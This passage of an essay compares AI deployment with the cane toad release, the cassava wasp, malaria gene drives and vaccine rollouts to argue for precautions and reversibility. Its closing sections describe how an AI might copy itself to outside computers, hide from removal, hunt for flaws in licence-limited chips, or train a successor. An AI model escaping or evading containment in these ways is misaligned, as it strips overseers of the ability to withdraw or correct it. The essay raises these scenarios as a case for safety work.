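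All of this goes faster with preparation. In January 1976, before the outbreak, the CDC proposed a law to compensate anyone injured by a recommended vaccine. An official in the Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem." Later that year the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government accepted liability for its side effects. This delayed the vaccine and made the public suspect that something was wrong with it. A government that might want to use a powerful AI in an epidemic could decide now who would be liable, who would see the system's records, and what results would be grounds for stopping its use.

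### Cane toads and the cassava wasp

These rules help little once an organism can spread on its own. In the 1930s, beetle grubs were eating the roots of Queensland's sugar cane. Growers elsewhere were already using the cane toad, a large, poisonous American species, to control insects. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* describes how they took toads from French Guiana to Puerto Rico in the 1920s, and 150 from there to Hawaii in 1932. In 1935 the Queensland authorities imported 101 of those toads' descendants from Hawaii, bred them, and released their young along the coast.

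The authorities relied mainly on reports from Puerto Rico, where damage to the cane had fallen after the toads arrived. They did not first establish that the toads would control Queensland's beetles, or find out what would happen to native animals that ate the toads. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the toads might become a pest themselves. The federal government banned further releases for some months, then lifted the ban.

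The toads did not protect the cane. The grubs live underground and the adult beetles spend much of their time in trees, so toads on the ground seldom encounter either. Growers finally controlled the grubs with insecticides after the Second World War.

The toads can lay 40,000 eggs at a time and now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres, about five times the area of the United Kingdom. The yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard, dies if it eats one. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports that the monitor's numbers fell by more than 90% as the toads arrived, and that it remains rare where they live. The lace monitor also declined at first but is still common in many areas that the toads reached long ago.

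The toads have also changed. According to *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations*, individuals at the western edge of the invasion disperse much faster. This is probably because the fastest toads reach new ground first and breed with one another there. Nobody intended this change, and testing the original 101 toads could not have revealed it.

Yet releasing a self-spreading organism in an emergency can also be the right decision. In the 1970s a South American insect, the cassava mealybug, reached Africa and began to destroy cassava, which some 200 million people relied on for food. Hans Herren, a Swiss entomologist working in Nigeria, looked for the insect's natural enemies in South America and chose a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in the mealybug. Scientists quarantined the wasps in Britain and studied them before Herren's team released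 any in 1981. The wasps spread across most of Africa's cassava-growing region and controlled the mealybug in most places, at little cost to farmers.

The wasp was as hard to recall as the toad, but its diet made it much safer. A cane toad eats almost any small animal, so it can thrive without the pest it was meant to control. The wasp needs mealybugs to breed, so its numbers fall when theirs do. Few other remedies have a limit like that. A general-purpose AI does not, since it could keep using the same computers and electricity after the emergency ended.

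The wasp's success was also unusual. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* reports that 74% of 2,384 introductions of natural enemies against insects and similar pests failed to achieve any control, as did 62% of 449 introductions against weeds. These failures usually meant that the pest survived, not that the introduced species spread harmfully. Even so, a remedy's success in one place is not enough reason to think it will probably work in another.

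### Gene drives against malaria

Malaria killed 634,000 people in 2025, about 6,000 more than the year before (Santhosh, 2026, *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says*). Most of the dead are African children. Some scientists hope to reduce these deaths with a gene drive, a genetic change that passes to far more offspring than the usual half.

In one common design, the drive cuts the matching chromosome where the drive is missing. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, so a mosquito that inherited one copy passes it to nearly all its offspring. If the copying never fails and the drive does the mosquito no harm, a mosquito passes on the ordinary version only if it inherited that version from both parents. If the share of ordinary copies is q, it therefore becomes q² in the next generation. If 1% of copies carry the drive at first, 72% do after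 seven generations and more than 99% after nine, which could take less than a year. An ordinary harmless gene that started at 1% would stay at around 1%.

A gene drive could spread a gene that blocks the malaria parasite, or one that makes female mosquitoes infertile, so that the population collapses. Either way, a fairly small release could protect people across a large region without anyone handing out more nets. This makes the case for an early release strong. If a drive halved malaria deaths, each year of delay would mean more than 300,000 deaths that it could have prevented. In *Weapons of Mosquito Destruction*, Pueyo (2026) writes that the world could already eradicate malaria if it chose to. Think Global Health complains that campaigners describe the risks of gene drives vividly but seldom mention the risks of doing nothing.

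The same publication nevertheless opposes rushing the mosquitoes into the field. Much of the research targets only one of several species that carry malaria, so a gene drive might fail where the others do most of the biting. It could also spread into countries that never agreed to it, and Dialogue Earth points out that nobody can recall the altered genes after a release. Mosquitoes might also evolve resistance to the drive, as they have to insecticides. A hasty first release could then ruin the best genetic target for a better drive later, and a visible failure could turn governments against the whole method.

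Researchers have designed drives that should spread less. In a daisy-chain drive, each genetic element drives the next, but nothing drives the first. The first element gradually disappears from the population, then the second, until the drive stops spreading. Other designs spread only if the altered mosquitoes exceed some share of the local population, perhaps half, so a few strays in a neighbouring country would die out. With both kinds of drive, developers must release many more mosquitoes and may have to repeat the release. Scientists have also worked on second drives that would overwrite a faulty first one, although these would also spread on their own and leave altered genes behind.

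No one has yet released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild. The Target Malaria consortium hopes to begin field trials in Africa by 2030, according to its *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026). In Tanzania, the Transmission Zero project has made mosquitoes that can block malaria parasites taken from local patients. These mosquitoes are ready to carry a gene drive but cannot yet spread the change by themselves. The Kenyan newspaper Nation reports that the project is aiming for a release in 2029.

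In August 2025 Target Malaria released a small number of genetically modified male mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. Regulators and the local community had approved the release, but the national authorities then ordered the project to suspend its work. The mosquitoes carried no gene drive, so they could not have taken over the wild population. If they had carried a working one, the order would have come too late to stop it from spreading.

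Think Global Health proposes that African research institutes and health agencies run the trials, under national regulators. The developers would supply mosquitoes and safety data but would not judge whether their own product was ready. In most AI releases, the developer makes that judgment.

Malaria also has safer remedies that are not being fully used. According to Santhosh, funding in 2025 was $3.55 billion, only 38% of what was needed, and most countries were giving fewer vaccinations than they had planned, largely for lack of money. The shortfall of almost $6 billion is less than 2% of what the largest technology companies spent on capital projects that year. A gene drive is not a last resort while that shortfall remains, though it might still be worth using if the shortfall were closed, because mosquitoes and parasites are becoming resistant to the older tools.

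The case for releasing a gene drive early is still much stronger than the case for launching a dangerous superintelligence. Malaria is killing people now, the gene drive would target only a few mosquito species, and the worst plausible outcomes are far less severe than human extinction. If scientists have good reasons to spend years on cautious trials of gene drives, an AI laboratory needs an extraordinary emergency to justify skipping similar precautions.

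### Which of these an AI resembles

Whether a developer can withdraw an AI depends on where it runs and who has a copy. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can offer it to a few hundred people, record what happens, and switch it off if something goes wrong, much as officials stopped the swine flu vaccinations. Withdrawal prevents harm from further use in both cases, but it doesn't undo harm already done. The vaccine stays in the patient's body, and dangerous code written by the model stays on the customer's computer.

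The Covid-19 vaccines are therefore a good precedent for quickly putting a hosted medical tool into hospitals under close observation, but not for launching a dangerous AI, which may be irreversible by definition. Anyone who cites them in support of such a launch has to explain how the AI could be withdrawn if its first month went badly.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and train away its safeguards. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. Publishing weights lets outsiders study the model and prevents any single company from controlling it, and for weak models these advantages may outweigh the danger. But the developer can't recall the copies if the model proves more dangerous than expected. People still have to copy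 and run the weights, so the weights resemble the toads when growers were carrying them from island to island.

An AI that copied itself to other computers would most resemble the toads in Queensland. The copies that were easiest to find would be removed first, leaving those that hid well or spread quickly. A very capable AI would probably need specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which governments can trace, so in that respect it would be easier to contain than toads, which need only water and insects. But it could also plan how to evade the people trying to remove it, which would make it harder to contain.

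Engineers could try to build an equivalent of a daisy-chain drive, for example by running the AI on chips that stop working unless an outside authority regularly renews their licence. This might contain an AI that does not try to get round the limit. But a misaligned AI might deliberately search for a flaw in the chips, whereas mosquitoes overcome a drive through chance mutation.

A release can also be harder to reverse than its makers thought. The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can pass from a vaccinated child to others. This often helps, because it immunises some of them too. But where too few children are immune, the virus can circulate for months and regain the ability to paralyse. In 2016 health agencies around the world withdrew the part of the vaccine that protected against one of the three types of polio, because the wild form of that type had gone. Descendants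 of the vaccine virus were still spreading, and have since paralysed more than 3,000 children.

A hosted model could also spread beyond its developer's control. Thieves might steal its weights, or it might copy itself to outside computers or help train a successor that inherited its faults. Switching off the original would then leave the copies or successors running. A laboratory that wants to start small and keep the option of stopping, as with a vaccine, first has to show that its AI will stay on the laboratory's chosen computers.
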